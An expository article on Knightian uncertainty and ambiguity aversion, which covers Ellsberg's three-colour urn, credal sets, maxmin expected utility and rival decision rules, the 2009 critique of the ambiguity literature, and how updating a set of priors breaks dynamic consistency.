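# Ambiguity aversion and Knightian uncertainty, from economics to infra-Bayesian agents

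## Uncertainty without probabilities, and Ellsberg's bets

Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, is uncertainty for which a decision-maker has no single probability distribution. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as in roulette, where players can work out the odds. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones.

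In one common economic model, an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents from AI alignment research, uses the same kind of set and the same rule, but does so because an agent much smaller than its world cannot have an exact description of that world among its hypotheses. The economic version came first, and grew out of an argument about whether uncertainty without probabilities exists.

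### Expected utility and Knight's distinction

The standard account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. The agent lists the ways the world might turn out, gives each a probability, and gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of probability times utility over all the possibilities, and the agent picks the option with the highest sum. If winning a bet has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the bet's expected utility is the probability of winning. An agent choosing among bets with the same prize therefore picks the one most likely to win.

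The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by their source. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer cannot calculate the chance that a building will burn, but can count past fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his case is so nearly unique that he has no similar cases to count. He must rely on an estimate, and perhaps on a second estimate of how far to trust the first.

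Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He needed the distinction to explain profit. A firm that knows the odds of a loss can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a cost like any other, and competition then brings prices into line with costs. In Knight's theory, only unmeasurable uncertainty leaves a lasting gap between prices and costs.

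Knight was less clear about how the distinction affects choice. He imagined a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but has no idea how many of each, and wrote that such a man, if he had to bet, would in practice have to treat the chances as equal. The man would then bet exactly as he would on a fair coin, so his ignorance would not affect his choices. This is in tension with Knight's remark in the same chapter that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is.

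### Savage's sure-thing principle

Later theorists had a good reason to think that Knight's category was empty. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 proposed inferring a person's probabilities from their bets. Someone who would rather have a prize depend on England batting first than on Australia batting first considers England more likely to do so, whether or not any statistics exist. Savage proved that a person whose preferences obey a short list of postulates acts as though they assigned a probability to every event and maximized expected utility. If the manufacturer's preferences obeyed these postulates, his hunch would amount to a probability, and his uncertainty would be risk in Knight's sense.

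Savage's theory depends heavily on the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options pay the same in some event, what they pay in that event should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a person would choose option A over option B if she knew that the event would not happen. If she knew that it would happen, she would not care, since both options then pay the same. So she has a reason to choose A in one case and no reason against it in the other, and she should choose A even without knowing which case she is in. Savage thought that no other principle of decision outside logic was so readily accepted, except perhaps the requirement that preferences form a simple ordering.

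In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg accepted betting as the test but used it to argue against the conclusion. If reasonable people break the postulates for certain events, and still want to after thinking it over, no observer can infer probabilities for those events from their choices. Knight's uncertainty would then have a meaning that anyone could check by offering bets.

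### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. If the probability that it is black is *p*, the probability that it is yellow is 2/3 − *p*. Four bets are on offer, each with a prize worth 1.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
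| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets on red and black, and then between bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. Most preferred red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second. An expected utility maximizer who prefers red to black must assign black a probability *p* below 1/3. One who prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow must have 2/3 greater than 1 − *p*, which puts *p* above 1/3, so no value of *p* is consistent with both preferences.

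The table also shows the violation of the sure-thing principle. Without the yellow column, the bet on red is identical to the bet on red-or-yellow, and the bet on black is identical to the bet on black-or-yellow. If the ball is yellow, red and black both pay 0, and red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both pay 1. Under the principle, a payment that both options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who chooses red over black should also choose red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow.

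No probabilities for red, black and yellow fit both choices, even if the subject distrusts the count of red balls. Let the probabilities be *r*, *b* and *y*. The first choice requires *r* > *b*, but the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction, because both bets in a pair offer the same prize.

Ellsberg reported that many people still prefer betting on red to betting on yellow after someone takes one red ball out of the urn. Red's chance is then 29/89, and a person who treats black and yellow alike should give yellow 30/89. These people give up about a 1-in-90 chance of winning to avoid the unknown proportion, which is evidence against the idea that they use known odds only to break ties between bets they think equally likely to win. Ellsberg also found that people switch at some point as the known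 odds worsen.

Assuming that the subjects know nothing about the odds does not explain their choices any better. All four bets pay 0 at worst and 1 at best, so a person who looked only at the extreme payoffs would be indifferent between the bets in each pair. The subjects use the fact that a third of the balls are red. They know more than nothing but less than the full odds, and a single probability distribution cannot represent this partial knowledge in a way that fits their choices.

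### The credal set

Ellsberg's description of that state keeps every distribution that the evidence leaves open. For the urn these are the triples

(1/3, *p*, 2/3 − *p*), with *p* anywhere from 0 to 2/3,

in the order red, black, yellow. This is a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Economists call it a set of priors. "Closed" means that the set includes its own limits, here the all-yellow case *p* = 0 and the all-black case *p* = 2/3. "Convex" means that it includes every weighted average of its members. The urn has only 61 possible compositions, from no black balls to 60, but a person might give some weight to each of several compositions, and averaging fills in the values between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee in which each member holds one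 precise opinion, and the belief belongs to the committee as a whole.

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. (For sets that are not closed, read "greatest lower bound" and "least upper bound".) For the urn:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
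| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If an event's lower and upper probabilities are equal, it involves only ordinary risk. The upper probability of any event is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. For example, the lower probability in the row for red or yellow is 1/3, so black's upper probability is 2/3.

Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but black-or-yellow has a lower probability of 2/3, because the distribution that is worst for black is best for yellow. For the same reason, the intervals only summarize the belief, which is the whole set of distributions. Taken separately, the intervals for black and yellow would allow both probabilities to be 0, but in every distribution in the set they sum to 2/3.

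Choosing between options with a credal set requires a further rule. The best known, maxmin expected utility, ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the set. In this urn, that means ranking bets by lower probability. This puts red (1/3) above black (0) and black-or-yellow (2/3) above red-or-yellow (1/3), as Ellsberg's majority did.

The set describes the belief itself, not a person's difficulty in reporting it. An outsider would also write down a range for someone who had a definite probability for black but was bad at reporting it. But then some single *p* in the range would account for all her choices, and no single *p* accounts for the Ellsberg choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Katie Steele. Anyone who wants to defend the choices as rational therefore has to hold that the belief itself is unspecific.

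### How common the pattern is

Ellsberg called the majority pattern "very frequent" but gave no counts. His evidence came from informal questioning, which he described as absolutely nonexperimental. He also found a minority with the opposite preferences, who chose black over red and red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow. These choices also violate the sure-thing principle, and he thought a person who looked to the best reasonable case could make them deliberately.

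Later experiments have confirmed the tendency, though not in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a robust feature of many subjects' responses, citing Camerer and Weber (1992) and Fox and Tversky (1995), but adds that Binmore and colleagues (2012) and Voorhoeve and colleagues (2016) found reason to think it is less common than the literature usually assumes.

Whether people avoid or prefer ambiguity also depends on the bet. Hill's survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018) uses a simpler version of the problem, also from Ellsberg. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, another holds them in an unknown proportion, and people tend to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. With ten possible colours instead of two, Hill notes, people tend to bet on the unknown urn. A single percentage for "ambiguity-averse people" therefore means little unless the bet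 is specified. It is safe to say that aversion is common when the known chance of winning is moderate, as in the three-colour urn, and that a model in which every agent is averse to every ambiguous bet overstates the aversion.

### Mistake, or a reasonable response to thin evidence

Defenders of Savage's postulates regard the choices as an error to correct. When Ellsberg tried his bets on colleagues, Gérard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates, or said they would. Howard Raiffa felt drawn to the choices that violated them, felt guilty about it and analysed the choices further. He favoured the view that people need more training in the postulates.

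According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) attribute the error to a habit carried over from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet probably has some advantage. When the subject is offered a bet on black, she suspects that the urn holds few black balls. When she is offered red-or-yellow, she suspects that it holds few yellow ones. Her *p* is therefore low for the first question and high for the second, and each choice maximizes expected utility given the suspicion behind it. But both questions are about the same urn, and if nobody has rigged it, her caution is misplaced. This is a good explanation of why the pattern might be widespread, but it is less good at explaining why people who understand the set-up and see the conflict keep their choices anyway.

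Ellsberg based his case on people who still wished to violate the postulates after reconsidering. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them cheerfully, and Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tested him, still wished to violate the sure-thing principle after reconsidering. Ellsberg was informally testing his own hypothesis on a handful of theorists, so their answers are almost no evidence of how common the pattern is. They are evidence against the claim that careful thought makes the pattern go away, because a few clear cases are enough to count against that claim.

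Ellsberg thought these people were responding to the quality of their information. Given everything she knows about the urn, a subject may find no more reason to expect black than yellow, and still wonder how far to trust that judgment. Hill lists Isaac Levi, and Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, among those who think such differences in the quality of evidence can justify different choices. The philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further, arguing that an agent who forces a definite probability onto every hypothesis fails to respect the evidence.

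Bayesians, who represent belief by a single probability distribution, can reply that they already account for how little evidence they have. Take an agent who thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely. She gives black a probability of 1/3, the same as red. If she sees someone draw a black ball and put it back, her probability of black on the next draw rises to about 0.45, while red stays at 1/3. Evidence therefore changes one belief more easily than the other, but this difference does not affect the bet she faces now, and she remains indifferent between red and black. The dispute is over whether it should affect that bet. Ellsberg imagined a critic who objects that the estimate already gives the bad cases their proper weight, so giving them more would count them twice. His cautious bettor answers that the estimate is based on very little evidence, and that she would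 rather have a bet whose value does not depend on it.

I doubt that a single draw from an urn can settle this.

If a bettor's best guess is that red and black are equally likely, she gives up nothing by betting on red, so a critic can't point to any loss. The stronger arguments against ambiguity aversion concern an agent who chooses more than once and learns something about the ball between choices. Hill calls this the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics, and adds that even a sound argument of this kind would have to be weighed against what the alternatives gain by taking account of the evidence.

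## The maxmin rule for choosing with a set of priors

Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility over the credal set. In statistics, Abraham Wald recommended an equivalent rule in 1950 for experimenters who have no prior distribution. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences amount to following the maxmin rule. Economists usually cite the theorem by the date of the journal version, 1989.

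### Acts, mixtures and axioms

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an act is an option that assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, here the colour of the ball. The bet on black gives the prize for certain if the ball is black and nothing otherwise. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

Two acts can be mixed half and half, which gives, in each state, a half chance of each act's outcome in that state. An equal mixture of the bets on black and yellow gives nothing if the ball is red, and a half chance of the prize if it is black or yellow.

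Four of the axioms are common to most theories of choice. First, the agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive. Second, her preferences are continuous, meaning that if she prefers *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, then some mixture of *f* and *h* is better than *g* and some other mixture is worse. Third, if *f* is at least as good as *g* in every state, she likes *f* at least as much overall. Fourth, she prefers at least one act to another.

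Expected utility theory adds a strong independence axiom, which has the same role in this framework as the sure-thing principle. It requires that an agent who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer a mixture of *f* with any third act *h* to the same mixture of *g* with *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this requirement only for constant *h* and called the weaker axiom certainty-independence.

The urn shows why they weakened independence. If the bets on red and black are each mixed half-and-half with the bet on yellow, the red-and-yellow mixture wins with probability ½(1 − *p*), which could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, while the black-and-yellow mixture wins with probability exactly 1/3. A person who chose red over black because she knew red's odds has the same reason to choose the mixture that contains black. Choosing between the mixtures is Ellsberg's second question with the chances of winning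 halved, so full independence rules out the choices most of his respondents made.

Mixing with a constant act has no such effect. If the constant act gives a half chance of the prize, the mixture with red wins with probability 5/12, and the mixture with black wins with probability between 1/4 and 7/12. She still knows the odds for red but not for black, so she has no reason to change her mind.

The last axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. She may like the mixture more because mixing can cancel out her ignorance of the odds. For example, she doesn't know the odds of the bet on black or the bet on yellow, but a half-and-half mixture of them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

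Write EU(*f*, *p*) for the expected utility of act *f* under distribution *p*. The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function and a closed, convex set *C* of distributions such that the agent ranks acts by

*V*(*f*) = the minimum of EU(*f*, *p*) over all *p* in *C*.

Her preferences fix *C* uniquely, and they fix the utility function up to the choice of its zero and unit.

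The minimum follows from the axioms in a few steps. For constant acts, certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the utilities. Every other act is as good as some constant act, and its value is that constant act's utility. Certainty-independence then implies that adding the same utility in every state adds that amount to the value, and that doubling all the utilities doubles the value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a sum of two acts' utilities is at least the sum of their values. A function with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions, much as a concave curve is the lower edge of its tangent lines. Since better results never lower the value, each linear function is an expectation under some probability distribution.

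The agent values each bet on the urn at its lower probability (red 1/3, black 0, red-or-yellow 1/3, black-or-yellow 2/3), so it prefers red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as most people do. The worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, and for red-or-yellow it is an urn with no yellow balls. The agent therefore uses different distributions to value different bets, which an expected utility maximizer cannot do.

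### What the set stands for

The theorem derives a set of priors from an agent's preferences but does not establish where the set came from. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) warn in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that it need not match any set of probabilities the agent was given or has in mind.

Suppose a woman values the bet on black at 1/6 and the bet on red-or-yellow at 1/2. Her set must then run from *p* = 1/6 to *p* = 1/2. She may know that the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls, or she may know nothing about the proportion but think the extreme urns aren't worth worrying about. Her choices among these bets are the same in both cases.

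Hill treats this as a serious difficulty. Ann is more averse to uncertainty than Bob if Bob accepts every uncertain act that Ann would accept in place of a sure amount. If they have the same utility function, Ann is more averse exactly when her set of priors contains Bob's, a result Hill credits to Ghirardato and Marinacci. A difference in taste therefore changes the set, which was supposed to represent only belief. Hill points out that in public decisions, climate scientists are meant to supply the facts and the public the values, but a set of distributions chosen for use in the maxmin rule may already reflect somebody's attitude to uncertainty.

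The difficulty matters less when the set is given in advance, as in Wald's statistical problems, where an experimenter writes down the distributions that could have produced the data. Gilboa and Schmeidler offered their theorem both as a justification of Wald's criterion and as an extension of Savage's theory. The count of red balls in the urn also determines a natural set, but even then the axioms don't require the agent to use it.

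### Hedging with a coin

Suppose the bettor lets a fair coin decide between black and yellow. Her chance of winning is

½*p* + ½(2/3 − *p*) = 1/3,

whatever *p* is. Either bet alone has a maxmin value of 0. The coin tells her nothing about the urn, yet it makes the gamble as good as the bet on red. An expected utility maximizer never gains from randomizing, because a mixture's expected utility is the average of its parts.

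Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against Ellsberg's choices. Ticket A is a bet on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if it lands tails. Ticket B is a bet on black if the coin lands heads and on red-or-yellow if it lands tails. Anyone with the majority's preferences likes A better whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer A. But whichever colour is drawn, both tickets have a one-half chance of winning.

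| Ticket | Chance of winning if red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 (heads) | 1/2 (tails) | 1/2 (tails) |
| B | 1/2 (tails) | 1/2 (heads) | 1/2 (tails) |

Each ticket has an even chance of winning, whichever ball is drawn. The majority's preferences seem to require strictly preferring one of two identical tickets to the other.

The reply is that the argument conflates two orders of events. If the coin lands first, the bettor then holds an ordinary bet on the urn, with any ambiguity that bet has. Averaging the maxmin values of the bets she might hold gives ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1/2 for A, and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6 for B. If someone draws the ball first and keeps it hidden, the toss gives her an even chance whatever the colour, so both tickets are worth 1/2. She can prefer A when the coin comes first and be indifferent when it comes last, without contradiction. In Gilboa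 and Schmeidler's acts, the coin comes last, since the state determines a lottery and the lottery then determines the outcome.

This position is consistent but odd. The coin and the ball do not affect each other, yet the holder of ticket B would give up almost a third of the prize's utility to have the coin tossed after the draw instead of before it.

The reply also depends on her re-evaluating each bet after the coin lands. If she judges the whole plan at the start, the same *p* applies to heads and tails, and both tickets are worth 1/2 in either order. It is as if an opponent fills the urn to make her lose. Randomizing between black and yellow protects her if he must fill it before the toss, but not if he can wait to see which colour the toss selected and leave that colour out. Whether an agent should keep to the value she gave a plan at the start is a question about updating, covered later.

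Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derived the maxmin rule without using lotteries as outcomes. Their axioms apply to Savage's simpler acts, which assign an outcome directly to each state.

### Other rules

The table lists several other rules that respond to the same problem. *C* is again the set of distributions, and the other symbols are explained below the table.

| Rule | How the agent chooses |
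|---|---|
| Maxmin | Highest minimum of EU(*f*, *p*) over *C* |
| Hurwicz | Highest α × (minimum over *C*) + (1 − α) × (maximum over *C*) |
| Minimax regret | Lowest maximum, over *C*, of [best available EU under *p* − EU(*f*, *p*)] |
| Choquet | Highest sum of (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ₊₁*) × ν(utility is at least *xᵢ*) |
| Variational | Highest minimum, over all distributions, of EU(*f*, *p*) + *c*(*p*) |
| Smooth ambiguity | Highest average of φ(EU(*f*, *p*)), with weights μ(*p*) |
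| Unanimity | *f* over *g* only if EU(*f*, *p*) ≥ EU(*g*, *p*) for every *p* in *C* |

Leonid Hurwicz's rule weights the worst case by α and the best case by 1 − α. Black is then worth (1 − α) × 2/3, which is less than red's 1/3 whenever α is above 1/2. The same threshold applies to the second pair of bets, so an α above 1/2 gives the majority pattern and an α below 1/2 gives the pattern of Ellsberg's minority.

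The rule is also consistent with the finding that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours. If the unknown urn could hold any proportion of the ten, a bet on one colour is worth 1 − α on that urn and 1/10 on the known urn. Someone with an α between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore prefers the known urn when there are two colours and the unknown urn when there are ten. Maxmin, where α is 1, cannot produce that switch. The drawback, according to Hill, is that we can no longer infer the set of priors and α separately from someone's preferences without controversial assumptions.

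Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, compares each option with the best one available under the same distribution and picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, or regret. A bet on red has a worst regret of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, when every unknown ball is black, and a bet on black also has a worst regret of 1/3, when none is. The rule therefore makes her indifferent between the bets in Ellsberg's first pair, and a similar calculation gives the same result for the second. Her choice can also depend on which other options are available. If a bet on yellow is added to the first pair, the worst regret from black rises to 2/3 while red's stays at 1/3, so she now strictly prefers red to black, even though she doesn't choose the added bet.

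Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility replaces the set of priors with a capacity ν, which gives each event a number from 0 to 1 and never gives an event a smaller number than an event it contains. Unlike probabilities, the numbers for two disjoint events need not sum to the number for their union. Hill notes that using these numbers in place of probabilities in the expected utility formula would lead the agent to prefer some acts to others that do better in every state. Schmeidler's formula avoids this. It lists the act's utility levels from highest to lowest, *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, with 0 after the last, then multiplies each drop *xᵢ* − *xᵢ₊₁* by the capacity of the event that the act yields at least *xᵢ*, and adds the results.

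If the capacity is given by the urn's lower probabilities, an act worth 1 on black, 1/2 on yellow and 0 on red has a Choquet value of (1 − 1/2) × ν(black) + (1/2 − 0) × ν(black or yellow) = 0 + 1/3. Its maxmin value is also 1/3, at *p* = 0. Schmeidler's rule and maxmin coincide when the capacity is convex, meaning that ν(*A* or *B*) + ν(*A* and *B*) is at least ν(*A*) + ν(*B*), and the set of priors consists of every distribution that gives each event at least its capacity. Neither theory includes the other. A capacity that is not convex can represent someone who likes ambiguity, and Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that many sets of priors do not come from a convex capacity.

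Variational preferences, due to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, take the minimum over all distributions after adding a penalty *c*(*p*) to the expected utility under each distribution *p*. The penalty is higher for less plausible distributions. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside *C* and infinite outside it. With intermediate penalties, the agent can be more cautious when more is at stake. For the urn, suppose the penalty is 1.5 × (*b* − 1/3)², where *b* is the probability of black, and infinite for any distribution that gets red wrong. A bet on black is then worth 1/6 if the prize has utility 1, and 1/8 if it has utility 1/2. The agent would therefore prefer a known 1-in-5 chance to the bet on black for the larger prize but not for the smaller one, which violates certainty-independence.

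The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replaces the set of priors with a single distribution μ over priors. The agent calculates her expected utility under each prior *p*, applies a function φ to it, and averages the results using the weights μ(*p*). Suppose she thinks the unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and φ is the square root. A bet on black scores ½√0 + ½√(2/3), or about 0.41, the same as a bet with a known 1/6 chance of winning. A bet on red scores about 0.58, so she prefers red. She also prefers black-or-yellow, at 0.82, to red-or-yellow, at 0.79. If φ were linear, she would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The model is attractive because μ can represent her beliefs and φ her attitude to ambiguity, whereas the maxmin set combines the two. Hill objects that she was cautious about black because she had little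 evidence, so her caution should be represented as part of her beliefs rather than by φ.

Truman Bewley gave up completeness instead of independence. Under his unanimity rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in her set, so she cannot rank a ticket on red against a ticket on black. To get a decision, Bewley added a status quo, which she keeps unless she prefers some alternative. She would keep whichever ticket she already had, so what she ends up with can depend on what she started with. The rule allows Ellsberg's choices but does not predict them.

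### Is the worst case too cautious?

The usual complaint about maxmin is that the agent ignores every distribution except an option's worst one. The bet on black has a value of 0 because there might be no black balls. If its prize rises to a utility of 1,000, the value is still 0, so she would rather have a sure utility of 0.001. In Hill's example, an agent who knows nothing about the mix of black and white balls in an urn, and who uses the full range of probabilities, would rather bet on black from a second urn that she knows holds 1 black ball and 99 white ones than from the first.

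A defender of the rule can answer that the set represents the decision maker's considered opinion, not just the information she has. If she finds these choices absurd, her set is smaller than the full range. This answer is correct, but it makes the rule's recommendations depend on the choice of set, and the rule doesn't specify how to make that choice.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues gave a more ambitious defence, which treats maxmin as a way to finish an incomplete ranking and uses two notions of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, illustrates the difference with someone who wants only to live as long as possible. The evidence on smoking would convince any reasonable person that she should not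 smoke. Gilboa judged that the evidence on mobile phones could not settle whether she should avoid them, so either decision was subjectively rational and neither was objectively rational.

The objective ranking follows Bewley's rule. It can satisfy full independence, because a proof that *f* is at least as good as *g* extends to their mixtures with a third act. But it leaves some pairs of acts unranked, and people still have to choose between them. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the set of priors as a panel of experts who each have a veto. In the paper's version of the urn, the number of black balls is between 15 and 45, so red-or-yellow wins with a probability between 1/2 and 5/6, while black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3. The experts disagree about which bet is better. Maxmin picks black-or-yellow because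 its lowest probability of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for red-or-yellow.

Two conditions link the rankings. Consistency requires the agent to choose in line with any preference she can justify objectively. Caution requires her to like a constant act at least as much as an uncertain one, unless she can show that the uncertain act is at least as good.

Consistency and Caution together lead to the maxmin rule. If a sure utility *x* is no higher than an uncertain act's lowest expected utility, the act is at least as good as *x* under every distribution, so Consistency requires her to like the act at least as much as *x*. If *x* is higher than that, the act is worse than *x* under at least one distribution, so she can't justify ranking the act at least as high as *x*, and Caution requires her to like *x* at least as much as the act. The only sure utility that can be exactly as good as the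 act is therefore the act's lowest expected utility. With a slightly stronger form of Caution that breaks ties in favour of certainty, the subjective ranking needs only to be complete, transitive and continuous, and uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence then follow.

The argument shows what a person must accept in order to accept maxmin, but the rule remains just as extreme. Consistency is hard to object to, but caution is much more demanding, as Gilboa and colleagues themselves say, and it looks wrong in the urn example. Few people would be embarrassed to choose a bet on black over a sure thousandth of its prize, even though they couldn't prove that the urn holds any black balls. Caution is more plausible when the constant option is safe and the uncertain one might end in disaster, which is why Bastianello and colleagues connect the rule with the precautionary principle.

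Gilboa and colleagues also describe an agent without Caution, who can use the full set to judge what she can prove and a smaller set inside it to make her choices. If the smaller set has *p* from 1/6 to 1/2, a bet on black is worth 1/6 and she still shows the Ellsberg pattern. If her choices satisfy full independence, the smaller set shrinks to a single distribution and she maximizes expected utility. The larger set isn't purely objective either, since people differ about what counts as hard evidence, just as statisticians differ about significance levels.

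### The 2009 critique

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) rejected treating Ellsberg's choices as rational and weakening the sure-thing principle to fit them. They argued that this makes agents respond to sunk costs and avoid information, an objection about choice over time. They also made two arguments that apply to a single choice. They explained Ellsberg's pattern as a misplaced habit of caution, and they argued that the "beliefs" in these models have little to do with what economists and game theorists mean by the word.

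Al-Najjar and Weinstein base the complaint about beliefs on the lack of a useful account of updating, but Ghirardato and Marinacci's result supports a version of the complaint that doesn't depend on updating. If a more cautious person must have a larger set, the set reflects more than belief. This is a bigger problem for maxmin than for the smooth model, which represents attitude to ambiguity separately. The argument from habit is a weaker objection to the rule than it looks. If caution serves people well when others can manipulate the odds, a theory of cautious choice is useful there, even if a laboratory urn is the wrong place to apply it.

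The critique drew replies from leading figures in the field, and *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) cites the exchange as an example of how heated the subject still was. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in the same journal issue that a person with no information on which to base a prior is no more rational for making one up. They held that being rational involves both making coherent choices and having grounds for one's beliefs, and that the two can conflict. The replies also included a defence of the models as explanations of economic behaviour, whether or not they are good advice.

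In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein granted that Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler had exposed important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They agreed that Bayesian methods do not settle what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. Maxmin does not settle these questions either. An agent who cannot justify a probability of 1/3 for black may find it just as hard to justify both endpoints of a range from 1/6 to 1/2.

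## How new information reverses plans made with a set of priors

In the examples so far, the agent chooses once and then sees the ball. Suppose instead that someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn, keeps it hidden, and announces whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent gets a prize worth 1. If it isn't, she guesses red or black and gets the same prize if she is right. She can plan her guess before the announcement, but she makes it afterwards.

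### From black to red

Before the announcement, planning to say "black" is the same as betting on black-or-yellow, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the urn contains. Planning to say "red" is the same as betting on red-or-yellow, which wins with probability 1 − *p*, and this could be as low as 1/3. A maxmin agent therefore plans to say "black".

She then learns that the ball is not yellow, and has to update a whole set of distributions. Prior-by-prior updating, also called full Bayesian updating, applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. If black has probability *p*, "not yellow" had probability 1/3 + *p*, so the new probabilities are

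red: (1/3) / (1/3 + *p*), and black: *p* / (1/3 + *p*).

| | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning under the plan, before the announcement | 1/3 to 1 | exactly 2/3 |
| Chance of winning after "not yellow" | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |

Red is now worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so she says "red". Her tastes haven't changed, and her plan had allowed for what she learned.

The worst urn for a bet on black is the one with no black balls. Before the announcement, that possibility did not make the plan worse, because the urn would have held 60 yellow balls and yellow also wins, so the two colors hedged each other. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she can win only if it is black, and she doesn't know how many black balls there are.

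The switch can leave her worse off than if she had kept her first ticket, whichever ball is drawn. Suppose she starts with a ticket on red-or-yellow, and a dealer charges a fee worth 0.1 for each exchange. She pays to exchange it for a ticket on black-or-yellow, which raises her guaranteed chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. If the dealer then announces that the ball is not yellow, she pays again to change from black to red. Her bet is now equivalent to her first ticket, but she is 0.2 poorer. If the ball is yellow, she wins as she would have with the first ticket, but is 0.1 poorer. An agent who foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first one.

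### Three requirements that conflict

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to still want to carry out her original plan after learning something the plan allowed for. Consequentialism, unrelated here to the ethical theory of that name, requires her choice after an observation to depend only on what can still happen. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, the amount yellow would have paid should not affect her choice.

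Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they rule out Ellsberg's choices. Suppose yellow pays 0 in one version of the game and 1 in another. Consequentialism requires her to make the same choice after "not yellow" in both versions. Dynamic consistency requires her plan in each version to match that choice, so she must plan the same colour in both. But choosing a plan is Ellsberg's first question (red or black) when yellow pays 0, and his second (red-or-yellow or black-or-yellow) when yellow pays 1. Most of his respondents answered red to the first and black-or-yellow to the second.

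The conflict also arises outside urn examples. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, cites a theorem by Paolo Ghirardato that an agent who satisfies both principles, along with some conventional assumptions, maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Anyone who wants to model Ellsberg's choices must therefore give up one of the principles or restrict the sets of priors and the observations to which the model applies, and economists have tried each of these approaches.

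An expected utility maximizer avoids the problem because the expected utility of a plan is a sum over states. If two plans pay the same when the ball is yellow, the yellow terms cancel when she compares them. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule divides the remaining difference by the probability of "not yellow", which is positive, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. For the urn, the black plan's advantage over the red plan is *p* − 1/3 before the announcement and (*p* − 1/3) / (*p* + 1/3) after it, and these always have the same sign.

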